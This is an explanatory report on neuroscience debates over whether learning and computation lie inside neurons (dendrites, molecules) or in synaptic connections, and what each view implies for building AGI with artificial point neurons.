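# Does intelligence depend on processes inside neurons rather than on the connections between them, and what would that mean for building AGI?

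## What would it mean for intelligence to lie inside neurons?

Most neuroscientists think that what a brain has learned lies mainly in the connections between its nerve cells, or neurons, including which neurons connect to which and how strongly. Engineers built artificial neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI, on the same assumption. A minority of researchers think that much of the brain's memory, or much of its computing, is inside individual neurons instead. The disagreement matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, because developers are trying to build it with artificial neurons that have almost nothing inside them.

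### How neurons pass on signals

A typical neuron has branches called dendrites, which receive its inputs, a cell body, and a long fibre called the axon, which carries its output. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and bind to the receiving neuron, usually on a dendrite. Each signal slightly changes the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane. Excitatory synapses make the neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make it less likely. The voltage changes spread along the dendrites to the cell body, and if their combined effect crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down the axon to the next synapses. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing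 Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, or more than a thousand connections per neuron.

Some synapses affect the receiving neuron more strongly than others. The strength of a synapse's effect is its synaptic weight. Activity can change this weight for a long time, which is called synaptic plasticity. Neuroscientists call the strengthening long-term potentiation and the weakening long-term depression.

The best-studied form of synaptic strengthening depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein channel in the receiving membrane. A magnesium ion plugs the channel, so it opens only when the neurotransmitter glutamate has bound to it and the voltage around it has already risen (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, *Local processors*, 2026). Calcium then flows in and activates enzymes that help to strengthen the synapse. So even the orthodox account of learning depends on chemistry inside the cell. The dispute is over whether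 those molecules hold the information or only adjust the strength of the connection.

### The point neuron

Modellers usually reduce all this to one line of arithmetic. A point neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the synaptic weights, b is a constant that sets how easily the unit responds, and f is the function, such as a threshold.

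Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8, where the negative weight is inhibitory. Its constant b is −1, and f gives 1 when the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the first two inputs are active and the third is silent, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, and the unit fires. If the third input is also active, the total drops to −0.7 and the unit stays silent. If learning then lowers the first weight from 0.6 to 0.4, the first two inputs alone give −0.1 and no longer make the unit fire. Everything this unit has learned is in its weights and its constant. The formula does not include where on the dendrite a signal lands or the order in which signals arrive.

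### How knowledge came to lie in the connections

The idea goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active, a number "independent of previous activity and position on the neuron". Connections had no graded weights, so a stronger connection was several equal synapses, and a single active inhibitory synapse stopped the neuron from firing. They proved that any net without loops computes some expression built from "and", "or" and "not", and that some net can compute any such expression that is false when all the inputs are silent. Nets of these neurons differ only in their thresholds and wiring. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that specifying the net would give psychology "all that could be achieved" in that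 field.

Their basic net was fixed, though, so it could not learn by altering its connections. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed how real networks of neurons might. Hebb suggested that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first more effective at firing the second. Hebb thought the contacts at the synapse most likely grew larger, but the theory did not depend on this. In 1973 Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo reported long-term potentiation, which looked like Hebb's rule operating in brain tissue.

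Engineers had by then taken up the same idea. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned by adjusting the weight on each connection according to whether its last prediction was right. Backpropagation later made it practical to train much deeper networks by working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The units hardly changed, and as Hu and colleagues note, today's AI still relies almost exclusively on point neurons.

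*Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes*, which defends the view that synapses store memories, in turn cites the success of deep learning as a reason for greater confidence in that view. That success shows that adjustable weights are enough for a great deal of learning. It is much weaker evidence that brains rely on them, because animals may learn by a different mechanism than machines do.

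### The cellular view

In *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023), the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch makes a general case against "synaptocentrism", Fitch's name for the orthodox view. One objection is that memories can last a lifetime, while synaptic weights change constantly and the small spines that carry most excitatory synapses keep growing and shrinking. Fitch thinks that even the longest-lasting changes in a spine's shape probably persist for a few months at most. A neuron can keep a longer-lived record in chemical tags on its DNA and on the proteins that package the DNA. These tags control which genes the cell can read, and they can stay in place for as long as the cell lives.

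Fitch describes four systems that both store and process information: gene regulation, networks of signalling proteins, the connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which) and electrical activity influenced by the shape of the dendrites. The connectome lies between neurons, so synapses still have an important role in Fitch's account, which is much milder than the claim that intelligence lies inside the cell.

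Humans have about 1,600 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Fitch points out that if each could be present or absent, the number of possible combinations would far exceed the number of synapses in the brain. But this compares a count of possible states with a count of storage sites. In the same units, 1,600 switches hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, whereas Fitch credits the synaptic weights on one neuron with 1 to 10 kilobytes. A larger estimate, based on 100,000 regulatory sites on the DNA, gives about 12 kilobytes, but only if every site could vary independently, which Fitch doubts. Tags on the proteins that package DNA could add more. Gene regulation is still attractive as a form of memory because it is stable and takes little energy to maintain, but Fitch grants that it is unclear whether adult neurons use it to record experience.

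### Storing information and computing with it

The idea that intelligence lies inside neurons often combines two claims. One is about storage, meaning where the brain keeps a lasting record of what an animal has learned. The other is about computation, meaning where the brain combines and transforms signals. In a point neuron, a weight is used for both. The 0.6 in the example above was a record of past learning and also the number by which the unit multiplied its input.

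A neuron might perform elaborate operations in its branches while storing every lasting memory in its synaptic weights. Or it might simply add up its inputs and keep its long-term records in molecules. Evidence that neurons compute internally is therefore not necessarily evidence that they store memories internally, or vice versa. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) criticize much of the research on memory molecules for failing to distinguish storing an engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves, from forming or recalling the memory. If blocking a molecule prevents an animal from learning, the molecule may be where the memory would have been stored, or it may only be needed to form the memory.

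### Three versions of the hypothesis

The first version is electrical. On this view dendrites do more than conduct signals to the cell body, because a stretch of dendrite can produce its own local spike when enough inputs reach it together. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, use a simple formula for this, in which each branch acts as a small point neuron and the cell adds up the results:

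output = f(weighted sum on branch 1) + f(weighted sum on branch 2) + …

Suppose a neuron has two branches with two synapses on each, all of weight 1, and that a branch responds only when both of its synapses are active. Two active inputs then produce a response if they are on the same branch, but not if they are on different branches. A point neuron with the same four weights would give the same output in both cases, because its inputs would total 2 each time. Such arrangements let one cell compute functions that a single point neuron cannot. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* surveys modelling studies in which these functions include "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active.

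Dendritic computation supplements synaptic weights, since every branch in the formula still has them. It mostly adds computation, but it also makes the position of a synapse matter, so learning could change that too. It can also add a very short memory. *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* (Burger, Rule and O'Leary, 2026) models dendritic spikes that last many tens of milliseconds and leave each dendrite with a brief, resettable record of its recent inputs. This record is useful for combining signals that arrive at slightly different times, but it is too brief to store a long-term memory, such as one from childhood.

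The second version is molecular and has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, molecules inside the cell help to set and maintain synaptic weights. Hardly anyone disputes this. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* accepts that many such molecules are involved, from enzymes to newly made proteins, but argues that their changes take effect at the synapse, which remains the site of memory. In the strong form, which I'll call molecular memory, the learned information itself is in the molecules, perhaps in RNA or in marks on DNA. The psychologist Randy Gallistel defends the strong form, arguing that animals store facts, such as distances, that associations between cells cannot capture. On this view, synaptic plasticity might matter only while a memory forms, and synaptic weights would no longer be the long-term store.

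The strong form faces two objections. Fitch objects that biologists know of no mechanism that would translate a pattern of synaptic weights into a sequence of DNA or RNA letters. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* raises the reverse problem, that nobody has proposed a realistic way for a cell to convert a molecular code back into specific weights. Neither gap disproves the strong form, and the orthodox view has a gap too. Mace and colleagues judge that the evidence linking synaptic plasticity to learned behaviour is strong, but that the orthodox view's boldest claim, that changes in synaptic weight are the primary and exclusive store, remains unproven.

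The third version is a proposal by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff that quantum processes in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's scaffolding, contribute to thought in a way no ordinary computer could reproduce. Synapses would still carry signals from cell to cell, so this version also supplements the weights, but what it adds is different in kind from the other two. None of Fitch's four systems involves such quantum processes.

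### What brains do and what intelligence requires

Even if one of these versions is true of human brains, an intelligent machine might not need the same thing. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a system that processes information, the procedure it uses to reach that goal, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Mace and colleagues compare these to the dish a cook wants to make, the recipe, and the ingredients and utensils. A cook can follow the same recipe with different utensils, or make the same dish from a different recipe. The definition of AGI above covers only what a system can do, so it allows any procedure and any parts.

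McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that several different assumptions about how a neuron behaves are equivalent. For any net of one kind, there is a net of another kind that gives the same results, though perhaps more slowly. For example, a neuron with a fixed threshold and some extra cells that inhibit it can replace a neuron that becomes harder to fire just after firing. McCulloch and Pitts added that this equivalence was formal and did not explain what real neurons do. A net of simple units might therefore match the brain's behaviour without resembling the brain.

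Many extra cells may be needed, since a modern network takes between five and eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron, according to Quanta Magazine. But a network without dendrites does not necessarily learn less well. When Wu and colleagues replaced the point neurons in image-recognition networks with dendritic ones, holding the number of adjustable parameters constant, the two kinds of network learned about equally well. The dendritic networks needed as few as a quarter as many units sending signals to the next layer, which reduces data movement. Their branches were highly simplified, with no timing or chemistry, so the result doesn't settle what real dendrites contribute. But it is what one would expect if dendrites made brains more efficient without being necessary for intelligence.

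Fitch sees little justification for keeping the point neuron if the aim is to understand how brains compute, but concedes that machine learning with point neurons works well enough for many practical purposes. Processes inside neurons could matter more for a whole brain emulation, a simulation of one particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the person's memories were stored in molecules, a copy of the synapses alone would leave them out. An AGI that learned everything for itself would have no such memories to copy, and could store its knowledge in whatever form its designers chose.

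Ordinary electrical and molecular processes can in principle run on a computer, however much computing power they need. The quantum version is an exception, because Penrose claims that some of what human minds do cannot run on any computer. If that were right, no number of simple units could reproduce it.

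## How much does a single neuron compute in its branches?

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they also produce spikes of their own. Neuroscientists once treated them as passive cables that weakened each signal on the way. If that were all they did, the point neuron would leave out little, because a distant synapse would act like one with a smaller weight. It is still unclear how much computing power a neuron gains from dendritic spikes, and how often its branches act independently in a working brain.

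### From passive cables to dendritic spikes

Most of the research concerns pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. A pyramidal neuron has several short basal dendrites around its cell body and one long apical dendrite, which ends in a tuft of finer branches.

An excitatory synapse raises the local voltage by letting positive ions into the dendrite. A second input nearby usually adds slightly less than the first, because the first has made the inside of the cell less negative and positive ions now enter more slowly. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) found this shortfall throughout their simulations of a human neuron whose synapses had only AMPA receptors, the fast glutamate receptors that open without a prior change in voltage.

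NMDA receptors can reverse the pattern. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, the voltage rise drives the magnesium plugs out of the NMDA channels. More positive ions flow in, the voltage rises further, and more channels open. This loop produces an NMDA spike, which spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch, according to Hu and colleagues, but lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. An ordinary spike lasts a millisecond or two.

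Suppose it takes eight active synapses on one stretch of dendrite to start the loop. Seven produce a modest bump in voltage, the eighth sets off a much larger spike, and a ninth adds little. If the eight active synapses are on eight different branches instead, they produce only eight small bumps.

Sodium channels throughout the dendrites also produce spikes, which are brief and local and can boost a strong signal without necessarily reaching the cell body. Calcium channels in the apical dendrite produce spikes that spread widely, last for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and can make the cell body fire a burst.

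Several NMDA spikes can together trigger a calcium spike. So can a spike that travels from the cell body back into the dendrites and combines with fresh input there. Basal dendrites mostly receive sensory signals, and apical dendrites mostly receive feedback from other parts of the brain. Hu and colleagues suggest that a burst can link a sensation to its context, because bursts are most likely when both kinds of input arrive together.

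### A small network inside one cell

The two-layer formula from the previous section fits this behaviour because a stretch of dendrite, much like an artificial unit, barely responds to weak input, responds strongly above a threshold and then levels off. The cell body then also applies a threshold. In experiments on slices of rat cortex, nearby inputs on one thin branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches simply added up, which supports the formula.

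Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested a two-layer formula on a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Such simulations divide the cell into many short segments and calculate the voltage in each. The researchers activated dozens of synapses across the apical dendrites and recorded how fast the cell fired. The formula, which had one S-shaped unit for each of the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches, predicted the average firing rate. This is much easier than predicting when each spike will occur.

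The cell is also a more restricted network than the formula might suggest. In a standard artificial network, every first-layer unit can receive every input. In a neuron, each synapse sits on one branch, so a signal reaches several branches directly only if its axon forms synapses on each of them.

Researchers still disagree about how many units to count. Hu and colleagues note that proposed units range from whole regions of the dendritic tree down to single spines. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes counting the largest number of NMDA spikes a cell could produce at once without their affecting one another. This gives a minimum, because branches that interfere when they spike together may still work separately at different times. The count also depends on activity in the rest of the brain, since a steady bombardment of background signals makes the membrane leakier and isolates the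 branches from one another.

### How one neuron can compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active, is the standard example of a function that a point neuron cannot compute. The neuron must have a threshold of zero or more so that it does not fire without input, and each input's weight must exceed that threshold so that it fires for either input alone. The sum of the weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires when both inputs are active too.

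A dendrite avoids this problem if it responds to moderate input but not to strong input. In the table, each input has a weight of 1. The point neuron fires when the total is above 0.5, and the dendrite spikes when the total is between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Input A | Input B | Total | Point neuron | Dendrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

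Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a spike of this kind in 2020. They recorded from pyramidal neurons in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count the work among the first direct electrical recordings from the dendrites of human cortical neurons. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that some of the dendrites produced calcium spikes that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger.

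The exclusive-or result came from a computer model that Gidon's team built to fit the recordings, and no one observed a human neuron solving an exclusive-or problem. According to *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*, in the same analysis the team attributed simpler "and" and "or" operations to NMDA and sodium spikes elsewhere in the cell.

Li and colleagues later tested whether the mechanism would work with the irregular signals of a living brain. They simulated three human neurons with two groups of excitatory synapses, each synapse receiving its own random train of signals. Either group alone could make the cell body fire, but both together held the dendrite at a high voltage that suppressed further spikes. This worked whether the synapses were close together on one branch or spread over several, but it failed when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant. Because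 the simulations included a calcium current like Gidon's, which weakens as the voltage rises, they show that the mechanism could be robust, but not that human brains use it.

Exclusive-or is also an easy test. A single artificial unit can compute it if its output rises and then falls as its input increases, as the dendrite's does in the table. So can a cell with ordinary thresholds on its branches, if input A excites one branch and inhibits another while input B does the reverse. Either input alone then activates one branch, and the two together cancel out on both. Gidon's spikes add a way to compute exclusive-or with excitatory inputs alone.

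### How large a network does it take to imitate a neuron?

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested whether deep networks could predict each of a neuron's spikes to the millisecond, a stricter test than Poirazi's. As Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* describes, they used established equations to calculate how the neuron would respond to thousands of random inputs, then trained the networks on the results. The neuron was a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, with 1,278 input channels.

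They measured success by a score called AUC, the probability that the network rated a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the cell fired than in one when it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, and the team treated 0.991 as good enough. The claim that matching one neuron takes five to eight layers is based on that threshold. The network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. When the team took the NMDA receptors out of the simulated cell, a far shallower network was enough.

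Two years later, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, 2023) matched the same simulated cell to the same standard with about 53,000 parameters. A version that first summed neighbouring inputs, as a branch might, needed only about 8,000, less than a thousandth of the original number.

The difference comes from how the two models handle time. Beniaguev's network kept no internal state between time steps, so at each step it had to work out the cell's condition from a long stretch of past input. Spieler's model has about 20 internal values that fade at different rates, much as voltages and ion concentrations do in a cell. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these values from the latest input. Much of the 10 million therefore reflected the choice of network, which matters for anyone using such figures to estimate the floating-point operations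 per second (FLOP/s) needed to simulate a brain.

Even the smaller model had to be more complex than a point neuron to predict as well as it did. When Spieler and colleagues removed its hidden layer, so that inputs could no longer interact in complicated ways, its predictions became significantly worse. The cell also appears to carry information forward in time, but only briefly, since internal values that faded over about 25 milliseconds were enough for good predictions.

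### Are human neurons more complex?

Beniaguev's method can also be used to compare species. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained networks of one fixed size on many cells and measured how badly the networks did, rather than finding how large a network each cell requires. PNAS published the study in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

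The team simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex, and drove them with random input. For each cell it trained a network with three layers of 128 units, and converted the AUC into a "functional complexity index":

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. It averaged 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells.

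Both the shape of the cells and their synapses contributed to the gap between human and rat neurons. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave the human cells rat synapses, the gap narrowed but did not close. Human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage than rat receptors in these simulations, which makes the cell's output harder to predict.

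The logarithm in the index makes a small difference in accuracy look large. The human cells' index of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994, which means the networks ranked about six pairs of moments in a thousand wrongly. The rat cells' index of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.997, or about three wrong pairs in a thousand. The team's published networks, *FCI neuron TCNs*, all score above the 0.991 that Beniaguev's group had treated as good enough, although the cells and test conditions were different. The cell models' names label their dendrites as passive, so the complexity presumably comes from the cells' shape and NMDA receptors, and not from calcium spikes like those Gidon reported.

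AlphaGalileo's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, compares humans with "other mammals", but the only other mammals in the study were rats. Large dendrites raise the index, so some animals with large neurons might score as high as humans or higher. Testing those animals would help show whether the index has much to do with intelligence.

Differences between people also provide some evidence. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, measured 72 neurons from 25 patients who had taken IQ tests. The neurons came from healthy-looking tissue that surgeons had removed to reach tumours or the sources of epileptic seizures. Patients with longer dendrites tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.51, so dendrite length accounted for about 26% of the variation in IQ.

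With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, running from about 0.14 to 0.75 by the usual formula. The median patient contributed only two neurons, and all the neurons in the study came from one part of the brain. The study found no link between the measurements and the patients' disease history, which makes illness a less likely explanation.

Even if the correlation holds up, it may have little to do with computation in separate branches. Longer dendrites have room for more synapses, so the correlation also fits the view that connections matter most. Goriounova and colleagues emphasize speed instead. In their simulations, cells with large dendrites could time their spikes to follow inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller cells could follow only up to about 200.

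### Predicting a neuron is not the same as using one

The prediction studies show that a deep network can imitate a neuron, but they leave open whether a neuron can do what a deep network can. Predicting the motion of a double pendulum for long also takes a large network, but nobody can train the pendulum to recognize faces. The studies therefore don't establish the claim in AlphaGalileo's press release that a single human neuron has computational capabilities "equivalent to those of a deep neural network".

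To be useful, a computing device must be able to change its outputs to suit a task. Beniaguev's network used its 10 million parameters to copy one simulated cell, but it could have learned a vast range of other functions. The cell had 1,278 input channels. Even if learning could adjust the strength and position of each one, the cell would have only a few thousand adjustable values, so it could presumably produce only a small fraction of the functions the network could.

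Beniaguev, Spieler and Aizenbud all fitted networks to simulated cells, so any errors in the simulations carry over to their results. They also used random inputs, whereas real neurons receive organized ones. A simpler model may be enough to describe what the cell does in the brain if the inputs to different branches usually rise and fall together. But if the brain arranges inputs to make use of the branches, random inputs may not reveal everything the cell can do.

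*What can a neuron compute* (2026) comes closer to measuring usefulness, because it describes a simulated neuron trained to perform tasks. The researchers trained a deep network to imitate a rat layer 5 cell. They used that network to work out how changing each synapse would affect the cell's output, and adjusted the synapses' strengths and positions accordingly. The simulated cell learned to classify images and sounds much more accurately than point neurons could. It also solved exclusive-or and 10-bit parity (reporting whether an odd number of ten inputs are active). Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the branches.

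This is much better evidence that one cell can compute what would otherwise take several point neurons, but it doesn't show that one cell is equivalent to millions of parameters. Parity, for example, needs only eleven point neurons. Ten of them can count the active inputs, with the first firing if at least one is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. The eleventh adds their outputs with weights that alternate between 1 and −1, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Classifying images may take more neurons. Another reason for caution is that an algorithm chose the strengths and positions, whereas a real neuron would have to reach a similar arrangement through its own plasticity.

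### Dendrites in living animals

Simulations and brain slices can show what dendrites are capable of, but not what they do while an animal is behaving. This has been hard to measure because spikes from the cell body travel back into the dendrites and mask the activity there. *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, July 2026) reported recordings fast enough to follow the voltage in the dendrites and the cell body at once. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* presented the results as the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently.

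The team recorded from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, while mice explored a virtual environment for drops of water. In familiar surroundings, activity in the dendrites mostly matched activity in the cell body. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body's activity soon changed, but some dendrites kept the old pattern. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that dendrites nearer the cell body changed faster than those farther away.

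In a completely new environment, by contrast, the distant dendrites changed first, and the cell body adopted the new pattern only after repeated exploration. When the mice rested afterwards, the dendrites repeated patterns from the task, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026). Attila Losonczy, who led the study, suggested to Scientific American that dendrites might serve as local "memory devices".

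The recordings show that the voltage in a dendrite can change differently from the voltage in the cell body. It is less clear whether the dendrite causes the difference. The neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau told Mesa that cells in this part of the hippocampus, CA3, are so densely interconnected that the surrounding network could produce what looks like independent computation in a dendrite. A dendrite might change before the cell body simply because its inputs had changed but were still too weak to make the cell fire.

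Another set of recordings gives much less support to the idea that branches act independently. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, measured the voltage in several apical dendrites and the cell body at once, in the part of the mouse cortex that handles signals from the whiskers. In awake mice, the voltages in branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.50. Measurement noise would have limited the correlation to about 0.85 even if the voltages were identical. Under anaesthesia the correlation was 0.73. Brief spikes confined to one branch occurred about three times a minute in awake mice, compared with 77 a minute that travelled back from the cell body. The team never saw one of these local spikes set off a spike at the cell body.

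Yet the branches could respond separately. When Wong-Campos and colleagues stimulated a single branch with light, the voltage rose mainly in that branch. They concluded that the branches' voltages usually changed together because the branches received similar inputs, not because the cell's wiring forced them to. A puff of air on the whiskers also produced long voltage rises across the dendrites, which may have been NMDA spikes and may have helped drive bursts.

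The two studies are compatible, since they cover different brain regions and the mice in the second were resting or anaesthetized. But an active task may not be enough to make the branches act independently. In CA1 neurons of mice navigating a virtual environment, two or three electrical compartments account for most of the voltage changes, and fast dendritic spikes almost always begin with a spike from the cell body. The several dozen independent units in Poirazi's simulation may be closer to a neuron's capacity than to its usual behavior.

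### Why synapses still matter

What a dendrite computes depends on where each synapse sits. *Clustered Inputs Maximize Efficiency for Stable Place Field Encoding* (2026) reports that excitatory synapses on hippocampal pyramidal neurons form clusters, mainly on the end branches. Clustered synapses could drive the cell body as strongly as randomly scattered ones while using fewer active inputs. At the same firing rate, they also let in more calcium, which promotes further plasticity.

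Synaptic strength also matters, but more in some branches than in others. In the same study, the response of the basal dendrites depended on the combined strength of their synapses, while that of the apical dendrite's side branches depended on where the clusters were. The simulated cell in *What can a neuron compute* learned entirely through changes in the strength and position of its synapses, so everything it learned was in its connections, although its dendrites made those changes more powerful.

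Real neurons may also change the properties of their branches. Spieler and colleagues cite experimental evidence for plasticity beyond synapses. A lasting change in how readily a branch spikes would be a form of memory that a list of synaptic weights would not include, though a coarse one, because a single change to a branch affects many synapses at once. A connectome that recorded the position and strength of every synapse would capture much more of what a dendritic neuron had learned than one that recorded only which cells were connected.

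## Why do some researchers think synapses cannot store what animals know?

However well dendrites make use of synapses, Randy Gallistel thinks that what an animal has learned cannot be stored there. Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, builds on *Memory and the Computational Brain*, a book written with the computer scientist Adam King, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Animals remember facts about the world, including distances, directions, durations and numbers.
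2. Later computations must be able to read these facts, often for purposes that no one could have foreseen.
3. A synaptic weight records an association between two things, and nothing can read a number out of it.
4. DNA and RNA already carry coded information in cells, and they do it compactly and cheaply.
5. So the brain probably keeps its memories in molecules inside neurons.

### Facts and associations

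An association is a link that lets one thing call up another. Gallistel traces the idea to the philosopher John Locke, who thought that sensations become linked when they repeatedly occur together. Gallistel says neuroscientists have kept Locke's theory but replaced the sensations with neurons and the links with synapses.

A bare link carries very little information. Suppose someone learns only that "JA" is associated with "BP". JA could be a town near BP, a solvent for BP or BP's partner in a car wash. Someone who learns that JA is BP's former wife can rule out the town and the solvent. Gallistel's test for a fact is whether it permits inferences like these.

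Animals seem to store more than links. A honeybee that has watched another bee's dance can fly to the food source days later, using the distance and direction that the dance conveyed. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes a 1995 experiment by Cole and colleagues that suggests animals also store time intervals. The animals first learned that an outcome came five seconds after a cue ended, and then experienced that cue followed by a second cue. They later responded more strongly to the second cue than to the first, although only the first had come before the outcome. If they had stored only links, the second cue should have had the weaker effect, because its link to the outcome was indirect. The result makes sense if they had learned when to expect the outcome, since the second cue came closer to that time.

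Brains also have to combine facts learned on different occasions. Gallistel imagines a parent deciding whether there is time to collect the dry cleaning before picking up the children. The answer depends on remembered distances, traffic, parking and the consequences of arriving late, and the parent learned none of these with that question in mind. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain* (2015), Gallistel compares this to a computer, which stores strings of 0s and 1s at numbered addresses and can fetch any two to produce a third.

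Animals almost certainly store facts and use them flexibly, but the examples don't show that their memory must work like a computer's. A brain could store distances in a format that suits its navigation circuits and faces in another, as long as the circuits that need each kind of fact can read it.

### Can synapses store a number?

Gallistel has asked many neuroscientists this question and reports that they are stumped or refuse to answer. At a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, several became angry or changed the subject.

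A point neuron receives only the product of each signal and its weight, and that product alone does not determine the weight. A signal of 2 through a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as a signal of 1 through a weight of 0.6. This problem disappears if the signal that reads the synapse always has the same strength. If that strength is 1, for example, the product equals the weight.

Trettenbrein (2016) extended Gallistel's case in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*. Jesse Langille and Richard Brown replied in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* that a memory belongs to a cell assembly, a group of neurons that tend to fire together, and not to any single synapse. If one assembly is active for stimulus A and another for stimulus B, new or stronger synapses between them let A evoke B. This explains how thousands of synapses can act as one memory, but it is still a theory of association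 and does not explain how a brain records that food is 300 metres away.

A group of neurons can represent a distance or a duration in its pattern of activity, and other neurons can read that pattern. A goal direction can persist for tens of seconds or more in the central complex, a navigation centre in the insect brain, according to *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories*. But, as Gershman points out, noise soon degrades a number that exists only as activity, so activity alone cannot explain how a bee remembers a location for days.

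Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, give a more direct answer to Gallistel's question. Ants and bees keep track of where they are by adding up the distance and direction of each movement, which biologists call path integration. In the team's model of the central complex, 16 neurons hold the running total as a wave of activity. Leaving out noise, the activity of each neuron is roughly:

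activity = baseline + k × distance × cos(direction − the neuron's preferred direction)

Here k is a constant, and the distance and direction describe where the insect is relative to its nest. The height of the wave gives the distance, and the position of its peak gives the direction.

When the simulated insect finds food, a separate memory neuron copies the wave into the weights of 16 inhibitory synapses. Each weight starts at −0.5 and moves towards 0 or −1, depending on how active the matching neuron is. When the memory neuron fires later, it subtracts the stored wave from the current one. The steering circuit normally brings the insect home by turning it in the direction that shrinks the wave. After the subtraction, the same circuit steers it to the food.

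Suppose one feeding site is 30 metres east of the nest and another is 40 metres north. The insect finds the eastern site empty and recalls the northern one. Subtracting "40 north" from "30 east" leaves "30 east, 40 south", so the steering circuit responds as if the insect were south-east of its nest. The insect then heads directly to the northern site, 30 metres west and 40 metres north, even if it has never taken that route before.

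The weights in this model hold a distance and a direction, and a later computation reads them and does arithmetic with them. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nothing can read a number out of synaptic weights, but it does not show that real insects work this way. Le Moël and colleagues hypothesized the memory neurons, though they argue that such neurons are biologically plausible. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes the mechanisms for storing, retrieving and choosing between such memories as speculative. The scheme also needs a separate neuron for each place, and it would not suit every kind of fact.

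Researchers have better evidence for the arithmetic than for the storage. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) identified neurons in the fruit fly's central complex that signal which way the fly is travelling, and showed how the circuit computes this direction by combining vectors. *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* found that neurons in this circuit also represent the fly's speed relative to the outside world. Adding up this signal over time would give the fly a running record of its path.

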